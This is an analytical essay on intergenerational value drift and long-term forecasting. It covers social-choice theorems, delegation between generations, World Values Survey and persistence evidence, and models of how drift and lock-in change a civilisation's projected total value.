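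The number of generations creates another difficulty. A billion years contains 40 million generations of 25 years. If each has the same weight, the founders have one forty-millionth of the total, and the ranking objective consists almost entirely of values that nobody can yet predict. A forecaster would have to guess what 40 million generations will want in order to define a good outcome, and then guess what will happen. Giving nearer generations more weight makes the task easier, but the ranking then depends heavily on the weights chosen. If each generation has 1% less weight than the one before, the first hundred generations, which cover the next 2,500 years, hold 63% of the total weight.

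### A theorem about changing preferences

Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, ask what a planner should do for a group whose preferences change in response to the planner's own decisions. In each period, every member has a utility function over the available options, and the full list of these functions is called a *profile*. The planner picks an option. This affects how satisfied the members are now and also, with known probabilities, which profile they will have next. The planner's score for picking option a under profile U is R(U, a). Kulkarni and Neth require four things of it:

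| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Pareto | If every member gets more utility from x than from y, x scores higher |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The ranking of x and y depends only on the members' utilities for x and y |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member has which utility function |
| Common unit | The ranking stays the same if the planner adds a constant to any one member's scale, or multiplies everyone's scale by the same positive number |

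They prove that a score satisfies all four axioms exactly when, under every profile, it ranks the options by the sum of the members' utilities. They then add the standard assumption that a policy is worth its immediate score plus the discounted value of what it leads to. The best policy is then the one that maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ f(Σᵢ Uᵢᵗ(aₜ))]

where Uᵢᵗ is member i's utility function in period t, aₜ is the option the planner picks then, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and f is some function that always rises as the sum rises.

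Such a planner will sometimes overrule everybody. Suppose every member would get a utility of 10 from spending this year's budget on a festival and 6 from spending it on schools. If the schools are likely to turn them into people who get 20 from every later year, and the festival into people who get 8, the planner chooses the schools. Parkes and Procaccia, who studied a similar model earlier, held that an organisation should never choose something when all its members prefer an alternative. Kulkarni and Neth reject that rule for long-run welfare because it leaves out the people the members will become.

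The theorem gives less support than it seems to for adding up satisfaction across ages. All four axioms are about how to rank options under a given profile. Suppose the planner adds 100 points to the score in any year when the members love music. Every option that year gets the same 100 points, so their ranking doesn't change and all four axioms still hold. But over the long run, the planner will push people towards loving music, even if that leaves them less satisfied. Kulkarni and Neth's formula has no such bonus, because it scores every profile with the same function f, but their axioms don't rule one out. Ruling it out takes a further assumption about how to compare people with different values, and the founders and heirs disagree about how to do that.

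The choice of f matters too. Without discounting, a policy with yearly totals of 100 and then 0 beats one with totals of 40 and 40 by 100 to 80 if f leaves the totals unchanged, but loses by about 12.6 to 10 if f takes their square roots. The discount factor matters even more over long periods. At 0.99 a year, satisfaction a thousand years from now counts for about one 23,000th of satisfaction today, which hardly gives each age fair weight. The model also has a fixed group of members, whereas most of the people in a projection have not been born.

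### A common unit

The fourth axiom requires a shared unit but doesn't supply one. Suppose the founders give cities 10 and wilderness 0, while the heirs give cities 0 and wilderness 8. Cities win 10 to 8. But a utility scale has no natural unit, so doubling all the heirs' numbers would describe their choices equally well, and wilderness would then win 16 to 10.

Pettigrew considers the zero–one rule, which rescales every self's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. Applied to generations, this would give the same weight to people who mildly prefer wilderness and people who would die for their cities. Another method uses fixed points, outcomes that matter equally to all the selves, and severe pain might be one. This could work reasonably well for Fernando at 30 and at 70, who have nearly the same nervous system and can compare experiences through memory, and it could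 also work for people a few centuries apart. But heirs with redesigned minds might never feel pain or hunger, which would leave little basis for comparing their values with the founders'.

A forecaster can stipulate a unit, but that choice may determine the answer. In the example, wilderness ranks higher if the multiplier on the heirs' scale is above 1.25, and cities rank higher if it is below.

### People who are easily satisfied

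If each age scores itself by its own values, either improving the world or producing people who like it as it is will raise the total. The founders' toy ranking, U = c × x, already has this flaw. A government that controls an empty planet can get the maximum score by building cities for people who want them, or by teaching everyone to want the planet empty.

The second way may take far fewer resources. Suppose the digital workers in some future economy rate their lives at 40 out of 100. Editing them to rate the same lives at 100 would take almost no resources, unlike giving them better lives, and would make their self-scored total two and a half times as high. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to the regime and living in a world that is perfect by their own standards.

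Bykvist deals with a small version of this problem. If satisfying any want made a life better, people could improve their lives by forming a wish not to have a headache and then not having one. He therefore counts only what a person positively favours. Most people feel neutral about not having a headache, so the trick fails. But this restriction doesn't help with the edited workers, because they sincerely love their lives.

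He also gives a case in which self-scoring conflicts with what everyone prefers. In his version one person chooses between two lives, but the numbers work equally well for two possible societies. Positive numbers mean that people favour a world, negative ones that they dislike it, and 0 that they are neutral:

| | Their view of world A | Their view of world B |
|---|---|---|
| People who live in A | 0 | −2 |
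| People who live in B | 8 | 6 |

The people in A are hard to please and the people in B are cheerful, but both groups prefer A. Bykvist shows that two attractive principles contradict each other in this case. The first is that a life is good for someone if and only if they favour it while living it. This makes B good and A not good, so A cannot be better than B. The second is that one life is better for a person than another if they would prefer it whichever of the two they led. This makes A better. Bykvist gives up the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better, and keeps the idea that what matters is how people feel about the life they actually lead.

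His conclusion is plausible as a claim about what is good for a person. Someone can accept it and still think a ranking of whole futures should include other things. A forecaster who counts only what is good for each person has to rank B above A, against the wishes of everyone in both.

Later gratitude is poor evidence for similar reasons. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus and wants a baby. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that child and will not wish she had waited and had a different one. Her future gladness seems a bad reason to conceive now, even though it would be real. In a later paper on nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices, Pettigrew takes up a related worry from Paul and Sunstein.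 If nudges are judged by whether people approve of them afterwards, a nudge can pass by changing people's values, and a lock-in can pass the same test in the same way.

Giving weight to earlier values helps, up to a point. Suppose the founders would score a world of edited workers at 0, while the workers would score it at 100. The founders would score a freer world at 90, while its less contented inhabitants would score it at 60. If the founders and the inhabitants of each world have equal weight, the freer world wins by 75 to 50. But if the workers' successors last for 40 million generations and every generation has equal weight, the founders' objection has almost no effect on the average.

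A more robust fix is to ignore or discount approval that somebody manufactured. That requires a standard for which ways of forming values are acceptable, and the edited workers cannot set it, since they would approve of the editing. A forecaster who applies such a standard to every age is using a fixed ranking again, one that gives a lot of weight to whether people like their lives and how they came to like them. This seems the most defensible form of the view that each age should count. It must also take account of how many people there are, because a rule that only penalised discontent would give a perfect score to a world with no people.

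### One generation that decides for the rest

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which Carlsmith discusses at length, C. S. Lewis imagines an age that learns to give its descendants whatever values it likes. Lewis argues that this discovery, which people would usually describe as humanity gaining power over nature, would give a few hundred people power over billions of others. Every later generation would be weaker, he says, however wonderful its machines, because someone else would already have decided how it would use them.

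Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thinks they did so within a moral order that they too had to obey. He compares them to old birds teaching young birds to fly. The new planners, whom he calls the Conditioners, would treat conscience as one more thing to manufacture, like poultry-keepers who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. They couldn't use their own sense of duty to choose which values to produce, because they would also be deciding whether people should keep a sense of duty. Lewis expects them to act on whatever impulses they happen to have.

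Making the process democratic would only partly answer him. Carlsmith notes that even if everyone alive took part, they would be a tiny group compared with the people they were deciding for. Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ future lives a reasonable minimum. At that figure, each of ten billion voters would be choosing for a hundred trillion people.

Carlsmith thinks Lewis is wrong to call all such influence tyranny. Breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain so that she loves joy instead of paperclips violates wishes she already has, but creating Bob instead, who will love joy from the start, does not. Bob also doesn't lack freedom just because somebody chose to create him knowing what he would want. He can think for as long as he likes and then do what he thinks best, like anyone whose character came from genes and upbringing. If careful people refuse to influence later values,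 less careful people, accident or natural selection will shape them instead, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think those are always better.

This is a good answer to the charge that Bob is a slave, but it doesn't make every choice of Bob's values acceptable. The dictator's loyal copies are all in Bob's position. Carlsmith accepts this, and lists other things that could go wrong: the new people might resent the values they were given, or their makers might have chosen values that the makers themselves would reject on reflection. He wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice like this. The founders can't ask their heirs for advice, because which heirs exist depends on what the founders do, but they can postpone the decision.

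### Deciding now or leaving it to the heirs

Delaying an irreversible decision lets people learn more before they make it, but the people who finally make it may have different values. A government that wants to make one huge investment in fighting climate change might do better to wait for more research, unless an opposition that doesn't care about the climate is likely to win the next election.

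Economists can model this as a delegation problem. In each period, one generation either makes the decision or passes it to the next, and some generation must decide before a final deadline. Later generations know more about the world, but their preferences have also drifted. Each generation's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision made and the one that would best suit its own preferences given the facts.

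Here is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that waiting k periods gains a generation 4k in knowledge and costs it 0.25k² in drift, so that waiting is worth

4k − 0.25k²

to it. This is highest at k = 8, where it is 32 − 16 = 16. It falls to zero at k = 16 and is negative after that. The first generation, in period 0, would therefore like somebody to decide in period 8. But the generation in period 8 judges by its own values, and it too would like to wait another eight periods. If it passed the decision on until period 16, the first generation would gain nothing by having waited. If the same thing happened again, and nobody decided until period 24, the first generation would be at −48.

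Each generation's choice depends on what it expects its successors to do. Suppose the deadline is period 50 and a generation that is indifferent between deciding and waiting decides at once. The generation in period 50 must decide. Those in periods 35 to 49 pass the decision on, because each would wait fewer than 16 periods. The generation in period 34 would wait exactly 16 periods, which leaves it indifferent, so it decides. By the same reasoning, the generation in period 18 would decide rather than wait until period 34, and the generation in period 2 would decide rather than wait until period 18. The decision is therefore made in period 2, after almost no learning, although all 51 generations, each judging by its own values, would prefer it to be made in period 8.

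A planner who gave all 51 generations equal weight would wait much longer:

| Who sets the date | Period of the decision | Worth to the first generation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (each generation decides or passes it on) | 2 | 7 |
| The first generation, if it could bind the others | 8 | 16 |
| A planner who weights all generations equally | 33 | −140 |

The planner's date is eight periods after the middle generation for the same reason that the first generation's date is eight periods after itself. A government might pay early generations to wait and recover the money from later ones, who gain most from the delay. In practice, it would have to borrow and leave the debt to people who never agreed to it. The first generation would need a payment worth at least 140 to prefer the planner's date to deciding at once.

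The planner would not always favour such a long delay. If values differ widely among the early generations but converge later, an earlier decision may be better because it takes more account of the generations that disagree most. The model also behaves differently if values vary at random around a constant average instead of drifting steadily. A generation then passes the decision on only if its own values are close enough to that average. A generation with unusual values has the most to lose by waiting, because it expects its successors to be more typical. Without a planner, the first generation with sufficiently unusual values would therefore tend to make the irreversible choice.

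## What the historical record shows about how values change

Whether a generation gains by leaving a decision to its successors depends on how quickly their values diverge from its own and whether that divergence has a limit. Researchers have good surveys for the last fifty years or so, but much less evidence for earlier centuries.

### How fast values change

The World Values Survey has interviewed people in more than a hundred countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its data to map the world's cultures on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religious faith, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance and personal freedom. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which uses the map to test AI models, reports that the two axes account for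 71% of the variation between societies and that countries' scores correlate at 0.92 and 0.95 from one wave of surveys to the next.

Correlations this high mean that countries mostly keep their positions relative to each other. Their values could still be changing fast, as long as they all moved together. Some attitudes have changed very quickly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, note that more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972, when the General Social Survey began tracking American attitudes. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question.

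Attitudes can change at very different rates, even within one country. *General perception of the diversification of child-rearing environments in Japan* reports that 88% of Japanese respondents in 1992 agreed that married couples should have children, compared with 71% in 2010 and, in 2021, 55% of men and 37% of women. If men and women are weighted equally, the decline sped up from about 0.9 percentage points a year before 2010 to about 2.3 after. But the share who thought that being a housewife was as fulfilling as paid work fell only from just over 70% in the 1990s to about 65% in recent surveys. A forecaster who wants a single drift rate for Japan would first have to decide which of these attitudes matters.

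Inglehart argues that people care most about whatever is scarce, and largely keep the priorities they formed when they were young. A country's values therefore change slowly after it becomes rich and safe, as people who grew up in safety replace those who didn't. In *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* (2017), Inglehart, Ponarin and Inglehart estimate that 40 to 50 years passed between Western countries becoming secure after the Second World War and reforms such as same-sex marriage. They also think that attitudes to sex and gender eventually reached a tipping point, when pressure to conform stopped holding the new attitudes back and began to favour them, so that they spread faster than generations turn over.

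### Changing minds and changing generations

Kiley and Vaisey tested how often adults change their minds for good. They used panels from the General Social Survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. In their *active updating* model, a person starts from their previous answer and adjusts it in the light of new experience:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ

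In their *settled dispositions* model, a person has a fixed baseline U, and experience moves them away from it only temporarily:

yₜ = U + vₜ

To compare the models, they predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁] + error

Here α is a constant and β measures how consistent people's answers are. If φ is 0.5, the first and second answers predict the third equally well, so changes between the first two interviews did not last. The closer φ is to 1, the more of those changes persisted.

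Of the 183 items Kiley and Vaisey tested, 75 showed no evidence of lasting change, and most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. For example, when asked whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If they had all been fluctuating around a fixed baseline, about 129 would have kept the new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The true number may be higher, because some of the 129 could also have changed their minds for good. If everyone who did so kept the new answer and the rest split evenly between the old and new answers, 37 people changed their minds for good, or 1.6% of the sample.

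That is still a small number, and on several questions lasting change was confined to people under about thirty. But if 1.6% of people permanently changed their answer every two years, about a third would have done so after fifty years. This may be why longer studies leave more room for adult change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panels and proposed a model in which early experience has a lasting effect but people can keep adapting. Kiley and Vaisey's method also misses any shift that moves everyone's answers in the same direction by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs it.

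Evidence from other countries also suggests that generational replacement matters. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024) found that generational replacement explains more of the change in opinion on issues people rarely discuss openly than on other issues. In *Gender gaps in patience, risk-taking, trust, and prosociality*, Kotschy and Sunde (2026) compared men and women in more than 100 countries. The average gap was 21.6% smaller among people born in the 1980s than among those born in the 1950s, and the difference remained after they corrected for age.

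If people's values mostly settle in early adulthood, death is an important cause of value change that a society of immortals would lack. This gives some support to MacAskill's expectation that immortal rulers could make a regime's values last. But it doesn't show that immortals would keep their values for long on the scale of the projections. At 1.6% every two years, half of them would have changed their answer within about 85 years.

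### Whether countries are becoming more alike

Inglehart and Welzel's theory implies that people shift towards self-expression as their countries become rich. Several studies reviewed in *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) fit this prediction. One found that individualism was rising worldwide, and another found that *emancipative values*, Welzel's term for values that favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, were spreading worldwide, though faster in liberal democracies. A third found that between the 1990s and the 2010s, 18 countries had moved towards the cultural traits of rich Western ones.

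Jackson and Medvedev asked whether countries' values had become more similar. They took the 40 value questions that appeared in all seven waves of the World Values Survey, with answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. They converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers in each country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages in each wave. A rising standard deviation means countries' values are becoming less similar.

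Differences between countries grew for 27 of the 40 values. From the first wave to the last, they grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children. Other values diverged much less, so the average trend is weak, with a standardised effect of time of 0.17 in the comparison of values and 0.05 in the comparison of countries. The divergence also slowed. For the values that diverged most, nearly all the divergence happened in the first five waves. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s.

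Countries' values can move in the same direction and still grow further apart if they change at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

The gap might close later. Suppose acceptance of some practice follows the same S-shaped curve in two countries, but country B is 30 years behind country A:

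| Year | Acceptance in A | Acceptance in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| 55 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 110 | 97% | 88% | 9 points |

Researchers with data from only the first 55 years would find strong divergence, although the countries were on their way to agreement. Inglehart and his co-authors estimate that values change 40 to 50 years after people become secure, so four decades of surveys could easily fall within a period of temporary divergence. Jackson and Medvedev allow for this possibility when they suggest that Saudi Arabia and Qatar may not have been rich long enough to become secular.

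Some of Jackson and Medvedev's results do not look like a delay. Average support for emancipative values has stayed about level in Asia and Africa while it rose on other continents, and some countries have moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. Attitudes to homosexuality in Hong Kong and Canada moved apart over two decades, even though the two had similar incomes throughout. Jackson and Medvedev think wealth may have led some non-Western countries to reaffirm their own traditions.

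Countries in the same region have meanwhile become more alike in their values. The standardised effect of geographical closeness on similarity of values rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the last, although similarity of income still mattered more. In Europe, politics may have contributed. Akaliyski and Welzel (2020), in *Clashing Values*, found that the former Iron Curtain was no longer a cultural boundary by 2014, while a new divide in emancipative values had grown along with a new geopolitical one.

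These results are evidence against the simplest version of Hanson's claim that the world's cultures are merging into one, at least among ordinary citizens. Hanson was writing about a global elite, which surveys of the general public hardly cover. The results are also a reason for forecasters not to treat the self-expression trend as humanity's steering objective. The trend has been strong in rich Western countries, which contain a minority of the world's people and may not keep their present share of global power.

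### How long cultural differences last

Surveys go back only a few decades, so economists who study longer periods look for traces of the distant past in modern behaviour. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2012), in *Persecution Perpetuated*, compared German towns that had medieval Jewish communities. In many of these towns, people blamed the Jews for the Black Death of 1348–50 and murdered them, while other towns left them alone. Nearly six centuries later, in the 1920s, attacks on Jews were about six times as likely in the towns with medieval pogroms. Those towns also gave more votes to the Nazi Party and deported more Jews. The connection was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration.

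Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, linked present-day gender roles to an even older influence, the plough. Using a plough takes more upper-body strength than using a hoe, so in societies that adopted the plough, men tended to work the fields while women worked at home. The descendants of these societies have less equal views about gender today, and fewer of their women have paid jobs, run businesses or enter politics. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found the same pattern when they compared countries, districts within a country, and ethnic groups within a district.

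Their results depend on the assumption that each place provides separate evidence. Suppose a study covers 300 towns that form 15 clusters of 20 near-identical neighbours. The study effectively has 15 observations. Its standard error should be about 4.5 times as large as the usual formula gives, so a *t* statistic of 4.5, which looks overwhelming, should be about 1, too small to be evidence of an effect.

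In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) tested how serious this problem is. He generated artificial maps of random numbers in which nearby places had similar values, and used one map to predict another. The maps were unrelated, but the method often found highly significant connections between them. He then examined 27 published persistence studies and found that random maps often predicted the modern outcome better than the historical variable did. In a summary for general readers, Kelly explains that one warning sign is that the studies' prediction errors are also similar in neighbouring places. In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, he turned the comparison with random maps into a standard test of whether a historical variable predicts better than random maps with the same spatial pattern. Conley and Kelly (2024), in a new paper also titled *The Standard Errors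 of Persistence*, added a regression method designed to deal with the problem.

The design of both studies partly protects them from Kelly's criticism. Voigtländer and Voth can compare towns with their near neighbours, which removes broad differences between regions. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. Among those who grew up in the same country, people whose ancestors used the plough had less egalitarian views about gender. This rules out an effect of where they live now, but their ancestors' countries are still neighbours, so Kelly's criticism still applies in part.

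A more general response is that places may resemble their neighbours for reasons that are part of the explanation. If ploughs spread from one country to the next and brought gender roles with them, correcting for every similarity between neighbours could remove the effect too. Plamen Akaliyski argued in a commentary on cross-national research that such corrections shouldn't be the default. The reply to his commentary points out that most researchers make no correction, and that reanalysing published data with the best available methods can change the results appreciably. Persistence over centuries therefore remains plausible, but the very high significance levels in this literature are not a good guide to how certain it is. Researchers are also more likely to write such studies when a tradition has left a trace than when it has disappeared.

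If the findings are right, a single drift rate cannot describe all of culture. Waves of the World Values Survey are about seven years apart on average. If a correlation of 0.95 between waves meant that countries lost 5% of their resemblance to their former positions with each wave, the correlation after 600 years would be about 0.01, too small to detect. Either part of the loss between waves is measurement error, or some features of culture last much longer than others.

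Persistent differences also don't imply a constant objective. A town that had a medieval pogrom could remain more antisemitic than its neighbours for six centuries while the whole country became more tolerant, or less. Founders who want their own aims carried out therefore have little reason to be reassured by this kind of persistence.

### Bias in judging change

Without surveys, people rely on their impressions to judge how values have changed. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether morality was changing. A majority reported a decline on 84% of those questions, and on 86% of 58 questions asked of 354,120 people in 59 other countries. Americans in 1949 were about as likely to report a decline as Americans in 2019.

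If morality had declined for 70 years, people should have reported worse behavior from others over time. Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 survey questions about such behavior, including whether respondents had been mugged or had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue, answered by about 4.5 million Americans between 1965 and 2020. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers.

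Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly bad news about strangers but forget bad events faster than good ones, so the present looks worse than the remembered past. If so, the perceived decline should vanish for periods participants can't remember, and it did. On a seven-point scale of how kind, honest, nice and good people are, participants gave an average of 4.27 to people in 2021, 5.13 to people in the year the participant was born, and 5.14 to people twenty years before that. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove that biased memory is the main cause.

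The evidence concerns everyday decency more than ultimate aims. When pollsters asked about particular groups, 59% of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. On such questions people may even be biased toward seeing improvement, because they grew up with the results of the trend they are judging. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a feeling that values are getting worse or better.

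People may also underestimate how much their values will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one experiment, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security and success. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. The difference was smaller for older participants, but it remained among those over 50. In another experiment, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform today.

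Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relies on people's memories of themselves. The study had partly answered this for personality by comparing its results with a panel of 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the score was 0.52 for the panel, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change, so people remembered past change accurately but underestimated future change.

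They made no such check for values, and Kiley and Vaisey's results give a reason to want one. If adults rarely change their attitudes permanently, people who predicted stability may have been nearly right, and those who remembered large changes may have been wrong. The illusion is better established for personality than for values. Still, founders may feel sure that they will always want what they want now, but people of all ages felt the same.

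### From decades to a billion years

Even a perfect record of stability would be weak evidence that values could last a billion years. Suppose that a civilisation's ultimate aims had a fixed chance of changing each year, and that they had not changed once in 5,000 years of recorded history. With 95% confidence, we could rule out only yearly chances above about 0.06%. At that rate, the aims would be more likely than not to change within 1,160 years. To have an even chance of lasting a billion years, they would need a yearly chance of changing of about seven in ten billion, which is nearly a million times smaller.

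Recent change is no better as a guide, because a trend in opinion has to slow down as fewer people are left to convert. At the speed of the 2010s, the share of Japanese people who think married couples should have children would reach zero in about 2041, which nobody expects. We also cannot tell from the surveys whether opinion is following a random walk that will go on forever or shifting between two stable states.

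Surveys also measure attitudes more than ultimate ends. Approval of divorce may rise because more women can support themselves, while people want happy families as much as ever. Such a change in means is hard to distinguish from a change in ends using survey data. Comparing countries is also difficult, because "obedience" or "justifiable" may mean different things in different places. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues dispute Welzel's claim that failing the usual tests of comparability makes little practical difference.

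The deepest problem is that the countries share one history, so adding more of them would not solve it. Empires, trade, migration and two world wars had linked the 76 countries in Jackson and Medvedev's data long before the first survey. Jackson and Medvedev say their results may be specific to the decades after decolonisation and the Cold War. Tomasik's comparison with our fish ancestors covers a far longer period but follows a single line of descent. Nobody has observed a second civilisation, or one whose members could copy their values exactly.

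## How a changing objective alters the projected total

The historical record cannot tell a forecaster how fast a civilisation's ultimate aims will change over a billion years. But anyone can work out how much the answer matters. Let v(t) be the most value that anyone could achieve per year at time t, by the ranking objective. If civilisation lasts for T years and a(t) is again its alignment, the total is

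V = ∫₀ᵀ v(t)a(t) dt

With a constant objective, a(t) stays at its starting value, a₀. Other assumptions about a(t) can change the total many thousandfold, even if the rest of the forecast stays the same.

### Six paths for alignment

The table compares six assumptions, with invented rates for illustration. In all six, v is constant and civilisation survives for exactly a billion years. The totals are in *full years*, where one full year is the value civilisation would produce in a year of perfect alignment.

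| What happens to the objective | Numbers used | Expected total | In full years | If a(t) had stayed at a₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays constant | a₀ = 1 | a₀vT | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Another objective suddenly replaces it, at rate λ | a₀ = 1, λ = one in a million per year | a₀v/λ | 1 million | 1 billion |
| It drifts gradually, with correlation ρ between generations | a₀ = 1, ρ = 0.999 per 25 years | 25a₀v/(1 − ρ) | 25,000 | 1 billion |
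| It is open to replacement until lock-in, which comes at rate μ | a₀ = 1, λ = μ = one in a million per year | a₀vTμ/(λ + μ) | 500 million | 1 billion |
| It improves towards a limit a* | a₀ = 0.1, a* = 0.8 | a*vT | 800 million | 100 million |
| Its holders compete with others on equal terms | a₀ = 0.01 | a₀vT | 10 million | 10 million |

Sudden replacement can be modelled as a chance λ each year that a new objective, worth zero on average, takes over. The chance that the original objective is still in place after t years is e^(−λt), so expected alignment is a₀e^(−λt). Adding this up over T years gives a total of a₀v(1 − e^(−λT))/λ, which is approximately a₀v/λ when λT is large. If λ is one in a million, the total over a billion years is a thousandth of what a constant objective would deliver, and extending the future to a trillion years would add almost nothing.

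The assumption that successors are worth exactly zero on average matters a lot. If their average alignment is b, the total is about

V ≈ v[bT + (a₀ − b)/λ]

With b at 0.01, the total is 11 million full years, most of which comes from the successors. The total falls to about minus 9 million if b is −0.01. Over a billion years, the average quality of all later objectives matters more than how long the founders' objective lasts, unless that average is between about −0.001 and 0.001. The same formula applies to Christiano's suggestion that values settle into a stable range, with b as the level at which alignment stops falling.

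Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers a civilisation that wanders between good and bad moral norms, so that its expected value is close to zero. He doubts the value would be that low, because the good and bad periods would have to cancel almost exactly. But the expected value could be close to zero without any cancelling. On a view that is demanding about what counts as valuable, nearly every objective a civilisation might happen to adopt could be worth almost nothing.

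Gradual drift needs different assumptions. Suppose each generation's values have a correlation of 0.999 with those of the generation before, that nothing earlier influences them directly, and that alignment is proportional to the correlation with the founders' values. After n generations, expected alignment is a₀ × 0.999ⁿ, which is 0.37 after 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years. The full sum is

25 × (1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + …) = 25/0.001 = 25,000

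full years, one 40,000th of the constant case. Parents who passed on their values this faithfully would hardly notice any change in their lifetimes.

However, undirected change does not always lower expected alignment. Tarsney describes a society whose moral values follow an unbiased random walk, getting better or worse with equal probability in each period. If reformers move it up one step, its expected position is one step higher at every later time, because nothing pulls it back. Tarsney's random walk is in the quality of the values, whereas Hanson's is through a space of many dimensions, in which almost every direction leads away from the founders' values. Founders who start at perfect alignment also cannot improve on it.

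Lock-in changes the result because it can preserve alignment that would otherwise have decayed. Suppose that, each year, the current objective has a chance μ of becoming permanent. The chance that this happens before any replacement is μ/(λ + μ). If it does, the founders' objective steers for the rest of the billion years, so the total again grows in proportion to T. Even if lock-in is a hundred times less likely than replacement in any given year, the futures in which it comes first contribute nearly 10 million full years, about ten times the total without lock-in. Gradual drift gives the same formula, with λ as the yearly rate at which expected alignment decays.

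If lock-in is known to happen in year L, drift at rate λ until then leaves a total of about a₀vTe^(−λL). Losing 0.1% of alignment a year would eliminate almost all of it over a million years, but lock-in after one century would preserve about 90% of the original alignment. Someone who expects lock-in this century therefore hardly needs to know the long-run drift rate.

Suppose moral progress raises alignment from 0.1 towards 0.8, with each generation closing 5% of the gap between its values and the right ones, as in the earlier example. The slow start reduces the total by only 350 full years out of 800 million. Starting at 0.2 would add just 50, so the starting point matters very little if progress continues. But if lock-in came after a century, alignment would stay at about 0.23, the total would be 230 million, and the starting point would matter a great deal.

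The last row of the table is Christiano's case, in which each set of values keeps the same expected share of resources, but luck makes its actual share increasingly uncertain. For example, the founders' heirs might start with 1% and use it perfectly, while everyone else produces nothing the founders care about. In the extreme, the heirs have a 1% chance of owning everything and a 99% chance of owning nothing, so the standard deviation of their share is about ten percentage points.

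This luck lowers the expected total if the first resources do the most good, for example if value rises with the square root of the heirs' share. A guaranteed 1% share would then produce a tenth of the achievable value, ten times the expected value of a 1% chance of getting everything. Founders who value resources this way would have good reason to insure against luck, for instance by agreeing with rivals to keep everyone's shares fixed.

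### Drift as a discount rate

Economists use the factor e^(−λt) to discount future money. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless stream of equal annual payments is worth about 100 years' payments now. Likewise, if worthless objectives replaced the current one at a rate of 1% a year, an endless future whose years would otherwise be equally valuable would have the total value of 100 such years.

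The reasons for the two discounts are different. Ord rejects *pure time preference*, giving a benefit less weight just because it comes later, and he points out that risk can have a similar effect without any such preference. Drift works like a risk because, although a good life in a million years counts as much as one today, the people in charge then may not want to bring it about.

Drift and extinction reinforce each other. If civilisation dies out at a yearly rate x and its objective gives way to worthless ones at rate λ, the expected total is about

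V ≈ a₀v/(x + λ)

Suppose x is one in ten million, λ is one in a million and a₀ is 1. The total is then about 909,000 full years. Removing the remaining extinction risk would raise it to 1 million, a gain of 10%, while removing drift would raise it to 10 million. A forecaster who leaves out drift would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of making a distant, already fairly safe civilisation even safer.

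### When nobody knows the drift rate

So far λ has been a known number, which it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 99% chance that λ is one in a million per year and a 1% chance that it is zero, perhaps because some unknown mechanism makes objectives permanent. With a₀ at 1, the expected total is

0.99 × 1 million + 0.01 × 1 billion = 10.99 million

full years. The 1% chance supplies about 91% of it. If the forecaster had averaged the two rates first and then calculated a total, the answer would have been only about 1 million.

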